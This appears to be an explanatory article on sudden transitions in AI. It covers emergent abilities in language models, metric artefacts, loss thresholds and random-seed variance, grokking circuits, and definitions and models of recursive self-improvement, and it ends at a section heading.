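# Sudden transitions in AI self-improvement and the emergence of new abilities

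## What do phase transitions, emergence and self-improvement mean in AI?

Sudden transitions in artificial intelligence (AI) are changes in what an AI system can do, or in how fast such systems improve, that seem out of proportion to their causes. Researchers look for them when developers make a model larger, train a model on its own outputs, or have AI systems do part of the work of building their successors. They disagree about whether these cases involve real thresholds or gradual progress that only looks abrupt. Part of the disagreement is over words. "Phase transition" comes from physics, "emergence" from the study of complex systems, and "recursive self-improvement" from decades of speculation about machines that design machines.

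### Training a language model

Most of the evidence concerns language models, programs that continue a text by predicting its next token (a word or a piece of one). These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. A training program sets the weights by starting from random values and, example after example, shifting each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced the prediction error. Researchers also call the weights parameters, and measure a model's size by how many it has.

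Developers train models in stages, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of medical images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the training program strengthens whatever led to good ones and weakens whatever led to bad ones. The reward for good outputs can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 improvements were coming increasingly from these later stages and from extra computing at the time of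 use, and less from size alone.

Developers track pretraining by its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that point is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text. Because that average covers so many kinds of prediction, a model can gain a particular ability while its loss hardly moves.

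Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, while one with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens needs ten thousand times as many. On an ordinary axis that fits both models, the smaller one would be almost indistinguishable from zero. Most graphs of AI progress instead use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, usually ten.

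A logarithmic axis also suits the way loss behaves. Some of the loss is irreducible, since no model can predict text perfectly. The rest tends to fall by a roughly constant percentage with each tenfold increase in compute, which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If one tenfold increase removes 11 per cent of the reducible loss, the next removes 11 per cent of what is left, but takes ten times as much additional compute. The slope of the line is an elasticity, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. In this example it is about −0.05. The line shifts as training methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about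 2.5-fold a year.

### Phase transitions

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the behaviour of a whole system when some quantity passes a critical value. In a bar of iron, for example, each atom acts as a small magnet and tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat shakes the atoms out of line. Temperature is the control quantity, which an experimenter can raise or lower. The order parameter is the number that describes the state of the whole bar, here its magnetisation, or how far the atoms point the same way. When the bar is heated to its critical point, about 770 °C, the magnetisation it can sustain by itself falls to zero.

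As a magnet is heated to its critical temperature, its magnetisation falls to zero without a jump. Physicists call this a continuous transition. In the simplest theory of magnetism, with temperature counted from absolute zero, the magnetisation is 96 per cent of its maximum at half the critical temperature, 53 per cent at 0.9 of it, 17 per cent at 0.99 and 5 per cent at 0.999. The curve grows steeper without limit near the critical temperature, and the last 1 per cent of the rise in temperature removes as much magnetisation as the first 70 per cent.

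The same bar can also produce a true jump if it is kept well below the critical temperature and the control quantity is an external magnetic field. As the experimenter slowly changes the field from "up", through zero, to "down", the magnetisation in equilibrium switches from up to down when the field passes zero, without taking any value in between. The density of water jumps in the same way when it freezes.

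Strictly speaking, a magnet's average magnetisation can have a real break or an infinitely steep slope only in the mathematical limit of infinitely many atoms. Physicists calculate this average from a sum over all the possible arrangements of the atoms. With finitely many atoms, the sum has finitely many terms, each of which varies smoothly with temperature and field, so the average varies smoothly too. A finite system has a rounded version of the transition that sharpens with size. When the field reverses, the range of field strengths over which the average magnetisation swings from up to down is a hundred times narrower for ten thousand atoms than for a hundred, and for a whole bar it is far too narrow to measure. Language models have finitely many parameters and finite training data, so "phase transition" can only be an approximation for them too. An experimenter can test how good the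 approximation is by checking whether the change takes place over an ever narrower range as the system grows.

### Emergence

Emergence need not be abrupt in the sciences where the idea is oldest. In *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. Wetness, for example, is a property of water but not of a single water molecule. Discontinuity and unpredictability often accompany emergence, but in McKenzie's view nobody has established that either is necessary or sufficient for it.

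Machine-learning researchers mostly use "emergence" in a narrower sense. Jason Wei and co-authors defined an emergent ability in 2022 as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that could not be predicted from the smaller models' scores. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object that this has little to do with any technical meaning of the word. They would keep "emergence" for cases in which success at a task goes together with a new and more compact representation inside the network. They compare this to describing a fluid by a few bulk quantities, such as pressure, instead of tracking every molecule. Their test is stricter than Wei's because it requires evidence from inside the network as well as a high score, but it is looser on timing because a new internal organisation can form gradually.

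### Four meanings of "sudden"

Calling a transition sudden can mean that it is steep on a graph, that nobody could have predicted it, that the mechanism inside the system changed, or that growth has become self-reinforcing. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

How steep a transition looks depends on how the graph is drawn as well as on the system. Krakauer and colleagues cite a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. On a logarithmic axis for model size, the line steepens at the middle model, from about 21 percentage points per tenfold increase in size to about 64. On an ordinary axis, the line flattens there, from 1 point per billion parameters to less than half a point.

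Unpredictability depends on what people knew beforehand. Water freezes abruptly, but its temperature lets people predict when. A small, gradual improvement in a model can still come as a complete surprise. Because this kind of suddenness depends on the forecasting method, a better method can remove it without any change to the models.

Researchers have to look inside a system to establish that its mechanism has changed. Suppose a network answers addition problems from memorised sums, and further training replaces these with a procedure for carrying digits from column to column. This is a change in kind, but the test score might still climb smoothly if the new procedure takes over one type of problem at a time. A score may also climb steeply without a new mechanism, if an old one becomes reliable.

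In self-amplifying growth, each gain leads to a larger one. If each improvement leads, one cycle later, to another half its size, the total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) approaches 2 and growth effectively stops. If each improvement leads to another 1.1 times its size, the gains keep growing with no built-in limit, although the first few (1, 1.1, 1.21) look unremarkable. The speed of progress is therefore a poor guide to whether it is self-amplifying. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI development as such a cycle and finds that plentiful money, computing power and staff can produce rapid progress without self-amplification. Self-amplification can also begin before any acceleration is visible. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a simple example of speed alone: if AI made research ten times faster and the factor stayed at ten,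 each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, but the curve would keep the same shape.

### Three settings

The simplest place to look for thresholds is in scaling, where developers train larger models, usually on more text, and compare what the different sizes can do. The control quantity is model size, training compute or pretraining loss. Researchers disagree about how steeply emergent abilities appear, whether anyone could have forecast them, and whether something new happens inside the network. Scaling does not involve self-amplification, because people decide how large the next model will be.

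Self-training adds feedback, because developers train a model, or its next version, on outputs that the model produced and a verifier selected. The verifier may be a checking program, another model or the model itself. Its accuracy is the natural control quantity, since it determines how much of the training data is the model's best work and how much is its mistakes. In self-play, a related method, a model creates its own opponents or problems, as a chess program does when it plays against copies of itself. The feedback takes place within a training procedure that people designed, and the procedure stays the same throughout.

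In the research feedback loop, the procedure changes too. AI systems write code, run experiments and look for better algorithms. Developers build the results into the next system, which then helps with the one after it. Forethought's early examples include AI that found better optimisation methods for training neural networks, in 2016, and a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, in 2022. The control quantity is the strength of the feedback, meaning how much additional research progress follows from a given gain in AI capability. Forethought estimates that the generation time, the time an improvement takes to go once round the loop, ranges from seconds for the software wrapped around a model to months for a better pretraining method and decades for a new generation of chip-making equipment.

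### Recursive self-improvement

The idea of such a loop predates the phrase "recursive self-improvement". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In the passage reprinted in Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Forethought credits the phrase to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001); Cunningham and colleagues consider its origin unclear, but agree that Yudkowsky popularised it and plausibly coined it. In a December 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky tied the phrase to a threshold.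 According to the summary in MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later LessWrong post, he argued that a process that is good at improving other processes should either stall or take off once someone applies it to itself, and that progress at an ordinary human pace would be extremely unlikely.

Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a machine able to design better machines need not set off an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or a shortage of something else, such as computing power for experiments, may limit progress.

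Writers since then have used the phrase to mean quite different things. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, sorted the usages in a 2026 note. All of them involve feedback, in which models' abilities help to make better models. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the phrase to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the percentage gain per year keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic use it most strictly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that Clark later allowed for both a "maximalist" version with that autonomy and a "prosaic" one in which the productivity of AI laboratories merely speeds up and compounds.

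Whether recursive self-improvement has already happened depends on how it is defined. If any feedback counts, it has been going on for years, since AI already writes code for new AI systems. If only full autonomy counts, then by Favaro and Clark's own account it had not happened by June 2026. Forethought uses the term broadly, whether people do almost all of the research or none of it, and whether the gains explode or quickly fizzle out. This broad definition has the advantage of leaving the strength of the feedback to be measured.

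Cunningham and colleagues avoid using the phrase as a technical term. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. This is self-amplifying growth in AI research, and it is distinct from automation. AI systems could do all of the research while progress slowed because good ideas were running out, and progress could sustain its own acceleration while people still did part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

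## Do abilities appear suddenly as language models grow?

In 2022, researchers at Google, DeepMind and two American universities gathered dozens of cases in which large language models could do things that smaller ones could not. Those models are now several generations old, but much of the debate about sudden abilities is still about how to interpret the researchers' graphs of these results.

### The 2022 measurements

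In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues mainly studied few-shot prompting, in which a tester gives the model a few solved examples and then a new problem, without further training. They counted an ability as emergent if small models did about as well as random guessing and larger ones did much better. They compared five families of models, ranging from 2 million to 540 billion parameters: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

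| Test | Smallest model above chance | Its training compute (operations) | Next smaller model in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.7 billion, 1.2 × 10²² |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13 billion, 2.3 × 10²² |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 7.1 billion, 1.3 × 10²² |
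| Word in Context (whether a word means the same in two sentences) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 62 billion, 2.9 × 10²³ |

On MMLU, the smallest GPT-3 model to score above chance used 14 times as much training compute as the largest one that scored at chance. On TruthfulQA, the corresponding gap between Gopher models was nearly 40-fold. With gaps this large, it is impossible to tell from the scores whether performance rose abruptly or gradually between the two models. The threshold for arithmetic is known more precisely, because compute less than doubled between the models on either side of it.

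The thresholds also differ between model families, so a compute threshold for an ability applies only to a particular way of training. LaMDA's arithmetic scores rose above chance at about 10²³ operations, more than four times GPT-3's figure. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models stayed near chance, although it had fewer parameters and used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that this may be due to differences in design and to PaLM's better data, which included more code and more languages.

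Test scores that stay flat as models grow can still rise at larger scales. When GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test, its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later passed without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

Some techniques also helped only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but helped those with around 70 to 100 billion. But another team soon got a similar benefit from a model with 11 billion parameters and a different architecture.

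Many of the cases came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests by 450 authors at 132 institutions. In *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), one of those authors reports that scores rose gradually and predictably on tasks that rely on knowledge or memorisation, but jumped at particular model sizes on tasks with several steps or brittle metrics. A metric is the rule for scoring a model's outputs, and a brittle one gives no credit for a near miss.

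The BIG-Bench team also measured how abruptly scores change with model size. They divided the gap between the best and worst scores by the typical change in score from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). The result is negative if the worst score belongs to a larger model than the best. If five models, from smallest to largest, score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the result is 40 ÷ 10 = 4. If they score 10, 11, 12, 13 and 50, it is 40 ÷ 1 = 40. But the result depends on which sizes the developers trained. If they had trained three more models between the largest two in the second example, with scores of 20, 30 and 40, it would drop from 40 to about 6.

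Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and classed 67 of them, about a third, as emergent. In 25 of these the ability appeared with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and in 42 only with PaLM. Another 58 tasks improved smoothly, 45 stayed at chance for every model, and 40 fitted none of these groups. No clear pattern separated the emergent tasks from the rest, and arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks. How Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks depends on what counts as "near chance". For instance, they list a periodic table task as smooth, but critics of the idea of emergence later used it as an example of a published emergent ability.

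### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models had probably improved smoothly, and that researchers' choice of metric had made this smooth improvement look like jumps.

Their argument starts from the loss on each token, which tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If the loss on the correct token is ℓ, the model gives that token a probability p = e^(−ℓ), which also changes smoothly. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the test gives credit only if every token is right, and errors on different tokens are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For a ten-token answer:

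| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

To plot this against model size, suppose that each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss on the task by 68 per cent. If a model with 1 billion parameters has a 50 per cent chance of getting each token right, models with 10 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters have chances of 80, 93 and 98 per cent. The chance of getting all ten tokens right rises from 0.1 per cent to 11, 50 and 80 per cent. The step from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters therefore brings the largest gain in accuracy per token but the smallest gain in accuracy on whole answers.

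Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. For example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster like this, more answers are entirely right than p^L implies, and the curve is less steep.

Small test sets make the effect worse. On a test with 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1 per cent. A model whose true accuracy is 0.1 per cent will score zero on such a test about nine times in ten, and will seem to lack the ability.

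Multiple-choice questions produce a different distortion. The usual metric gives one point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and nothing otherwise. With two options, a rise in the right option's probability from 49 to 51 per cent changes the score from zero to one, while a rise from 51 to 99 per cent adds nothing. The average over many questions jumps only if many answers switch from wrong to right at about the same model size. If some questions are much harder than others, their answers switch at different sizes and the average rises gradually.

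### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump at the largest size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. Using more test problems, they also found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance, and that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L implies.

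This is strong evidence for arithmetic, since only the scoring changed. It is weaker evidence for the exact shape of the curve, because the largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest and no models in between were available.

Schaeffer and colleagues examined which metrics the reported jumps on BIG-Bench depended on. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergence. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list, two metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases: exact match with the target text, and the all-or-nothing score for multiple choice. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics, since common metrics will show more jumps for that reason alone. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are some 88,000 combinations,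 and a few will look abrupt by chance.

They then rescored LaMDA with the Brier score on multiple-choice tasks where it had shown jumps, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others).

Schaeffer and colleagues also set out to create sudden abilities in image recognition, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only the photographs whose error was below a fixed limit, the count rose sharply at a certain size. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for labelling every image in a set correctly. A metric can therefore produce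 a jump without a sudden change in the model, though this does not establish that metrics produced all the jumps in language models. The researchers said that language models might still have emergent abilities, and limited their claim to the cases published by then.

### Does partial credit matter?

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss of small LaMDA models was already falling with scale while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered exact-match scoring "at best an incomplete explanation". Many of the tasks with abrupt jumps were multiple-choice, so small errors could not accumulate over a long answer. On three tasks that required longer answers, scores still jumped under metrics that gave partial credit.

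Another reply is that an all-or-nothing metric is right for some tasks. For example, a bank can't use an account number with only nine of its ten digits right. Quanta Magazine reported Wei's view that in arithmetic the correct answer is what matters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the choice between metrics depends partly on what counts as mastering the task.

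This reply holds for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model. Usefulness can rise steeply while the underlying skill improves steadily, and the effect grows with the length of the task. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes fewer than 1 task in 100. At 99 per cent it completes about 37, and at 99.9 per cent about 90. But this steep rise comes from multiplying the chances of success at each step, so it isn't evidence that the model works in a new way.

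### Thresholds in pretraining loss

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested, and reports that underlying measures such as loss change smoothly and predictably. That fairly describes loss averaged over ordinary text, but some abilities have a threshold even on continuous measures.

The main evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on different amounts of the same English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whether they were small models trained on a lot of text or larger ones trained on less.

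On eight of the test sets, which covered areas such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 11 per cent for the correct next token. Past this threshold, scores rose gradually rather than jumping.

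A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. Suppose, for illustration, that the irreducible loss is 1.7 and each tenfold increase in size halves the rest of the loss. If models with 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters then have losses of 2.7, 2.2 and 1.95, performance on a task with a threshold at 2.2 stays at chance up to 10 billion parameters and improves from there. With a threshold of 2.15, the critical size would be about 14 billion, so a small error in the estimated loss shifts the predicted size a lot.

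Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring method had created the bend. For MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the right option, and the threshold stayed where it was. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that it can do so without the model getting any better at answering the questions. Suppose there are four options, each correct equally often. A model that ignores the question and always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that also ignores the question but gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, half as much.

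Measures based only on the probability of the right answer have the same problem. A model might at first give each of the letters A to D a 1 per cent chance of coming next, and later 20 per cent, because it has learned that a letter should follow. The right answer is then 20 times as probable, but the model is still guessing. Wei and colleagues saw something similar in three multiple-choice tasks, where the probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together across the smaller models and separated only at a larger size. Continuous metrics can therefore mislead too, by hiding a threshold rather than creating one as all-or-nothing metrics can.

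Du and colleagues suspect that this also explains why LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on those tasks, but this depends on an assumption about how the published scores were scaled. Their own evidence is also limited, because they tried continuous metrics on the two exam tests but not on the mathematics problems. The 2.2 figure is not universal, because the loss depends on the text and on how the developers divide it into tokens.

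### When identical models turn out differently

Most graphs of ability against size show one training run for each model. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models doing well on the longer numbers and others mostly failing. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average score of the successful ones, but the most common score jumped from low to high.

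Suppose, for example, that successful training runs score 90 per cent and failed runs 5 per cent, and that at four increasing model sizes 10, 40, 60 and 90 per cent of runs succeed. The average score rises steadily, from 14 to 39, 56 and 82 per cent. A researcher who trains one model at each size will most likely see scores of 5, 5, 90 and 90 per cent, and may conclude that the ability appears suddenly between the second and third sizes. Another researcher using different random seeds may see the jump earlier or later. The average is also misleading, because no individual model scores near 39 or 56 per cent.

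Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. The smallest models never succeeded at the longer additions. Successful runs first appeared, quite abruptly, when the network had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer (an attention head is a component that draws information from earlier tokens). Most runs still failed until the models were considerably larger, so a single run at each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

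The results still split into two groups when the researchers replaced exact accuracy with the loss on the worst token in each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split.

They found the same split in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Training it from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times and continued training each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, some copies still scored near zero while others reached 25 per cent, the level of guessing, or better. Above 20 per cent, all the copies scored around that level or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter version did so reliably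 at 10 per cent. Across the copies, the loss on the exam questions also fell into two groups, while the training loss had a single smooth peak. Much of the sudden gain came from learning to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format rather than from learning the subjects.

In a third experiment, the models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, models with three layers scored around 70 per cent and followed neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent. Most scored 100 per cent, but a few scored zero because they had learned the word-order rule.

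Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked such differences during training. They used Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from many stages of training, and compared ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. In a given run, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The timing varied between seeds, and the jump came earlier on average in larger models. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned the task, while at smaller sizes some never did. The jump coincided with new patterns in the attention heads, which are part of how circuits form during training.

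These results explain how an ability can be both sudden and gradual. Each training run acquires it abruptly, at an unpredictable moment. Larger models tend to acquire it sooner, so the share of runs that have it by the end of training rises gradually with size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) adds that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, can change abruptly at the same time, which suggests a genuine change rather than an artefact of scoring.

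All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Training hundreds of copies of a very large model would be too expensive, so nobody knows how much of the difference between two such models is due to their size and how much is due to chance in training.

### Which kind of suddenness?

There is good evidence that some measures of ability rise steeply, but which measure does so differs from case to case. In GPT-3's arithmetic, the share of perfect answers rose steeply while the number of wrong digits changed smoothly. On MMLU and C-Eval, improvement starts at a definite point, even under a different metric, and is then gradual. In small models, performance does change abruptly within single training runs, even on continuous measures. These cases don't show that abrupt improvement is typical, since only a minority of BIG-Bench tasks were classed as emergent and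 eight of the twelve test sets studied by Du and colleagues improved from the start.

Wei and colleagues called these changes "phase transitions", a term that implies more than a steep rise. Krakauer and colleagues object that temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" combines billions of interdependent parameters with a vast body of text. Measuring pretraining loss instead of scale partly answers this objection, because loss reduces model size and quantity of data to one number that predicts scores well, at least for models trained on the same text. But a bend in the scores followed by a gradual climb does not establish a phase transition without evidence that the change sharpens as models grow.

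There is limited support for the claim that new abilities are unpredictable. In 2022, extrapolating from small models' scores would not have predicted many of the results, and GPT-3's developers misread its failure on Word in Context. Quanta Magazine quoted the computer scientist Tianshi Li's reply to the mirage argument, that the abilities remain unpredictable as long as nobody can say in advance which metrics will jump, or when. But loss and finer-grained scores often contained information missing from the headline scores, so part of the surprise came from the forecasting method. Krakauer and colleagues cite work by Sheng Lu and co-authors, who attribute many supposedly emergent abilities to a more general and predictable improvement in how well larger models use the examples and instructions in a prompt.

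Test scores cannot show that a model's mechanism has changed. Krakauer and colleagues compare a sudden gain to a computer program that works only once its last piece is in place, so its performance jumps without any new organisation arising. They distinguish systems like crystals, where order arises from many simple and nearly identical parts, from systems like brains, economies and language models, which absorb their structure from a complicated environment. Training adjusts every weight in a language model individually, so a new skill may just be something else the model has absorbed from the text. Baherwani and colleagues' attention patterns are a step towards the internal evidence that Krakauer and colleagues require, though only for simple tasks in small models.

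Self-amplifying growth does not come into these experiments, because people chose the size of every model.

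## What changes inside a network when an ability appears abruptly?

To find out whether a network's mechanism changes as an ability forms, researchers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and compare how they work. The network's size stays fixed, so the control quantity is the amount of training. In the best-understood cases, a new mechanism builds up gradually before the test score jumps. Most of these cases are small networks that learn a single narrow task.

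### Grokking

Grokking is a long delay between learning the training examples and getting unseen examples right. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it in small networks that filled in tables of arithmetic. In modular addition, one of the tasks, numbers wrap round like hours on a clock, so on a clock with 97 hours, 90 + 10 is 3. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so it wasn't told that 4 comes after 3. The researchers trained it on part of the table and tested it on the rest, so memorising the training entries did not help with the test.

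The most striking delay came with modular division. A network with about 400,000 parameters, trained on half the table, got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about 100,000 steps, and it didn't get nearly all the entries right until close to 1 million. This rise took up most of the run, though it looks like a late jump on a logarithmic axis.

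The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a task about combining permutations, when the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the table, each percentage point removed lengthened the median time to success by 40 to 50 per cent. Going from 30 to 25 per cent would therefore make training five to eight times as long. With much more data, the training and test scores rose together with little delay.

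### A circuit that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network computes. They trained it to add on a clock with 113 hours, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Inside it they found a circuit, a group of connected parts that together carry out one computation.

The circuit turns addition into rotation:

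1. It represents each number *a* as an angle, *ka*/113 of a full turn, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 14, going from one number to the next is a turn of about 45 degrees. The network stores the sine and cosine of the angle.
2. It combines the sines and cosines for *a* and *b*, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for *a* + *b*.
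3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*. The right answer leaves a whole number of turns, so its cosine is 1, the highest possible value.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the right answer gets 1 and an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and the answer that is off by 8 gets about 1.4.

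Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the network's predictions much worse. Deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been making the predictions worse.

They then went back through the checkpoints with two new measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, and tracks how well the circuit works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are missing, and tracks how much the network can still do from memory. Training fell into three phases (an epoch is one pass through the training set):

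| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Circuit alone (restricted loss) | Without the circuit (excluded loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the second phase, the circuit gradually took over from memorised answers, but neither the training loss nor the test loss showed it. The remaining memorised answers still distorted predictions for unseen pairs. Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step, eventually removed them because the circuit could produce the same answers with smaller weights. The test score therefore jumped when the memorised answers were removed, after the circuit had already formed.

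The two measures are less useful for prediction. The researchers could calculate them only because they already knew the five frequencies from the finished network, and they acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

Grokking also depends on how researchers set up the training. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar constraint, yet Power and colleagues' network grokked in a million-step run without weight decay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay in generalizing to the size of the weights. As the weights get larger, the training loss falls and then stays low, while the test loss falls and then rises. A network whose weights are too large can therefore fit its training data but fail on new cases until the weights shrink. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking with images, text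 and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic.

### Hidden progress

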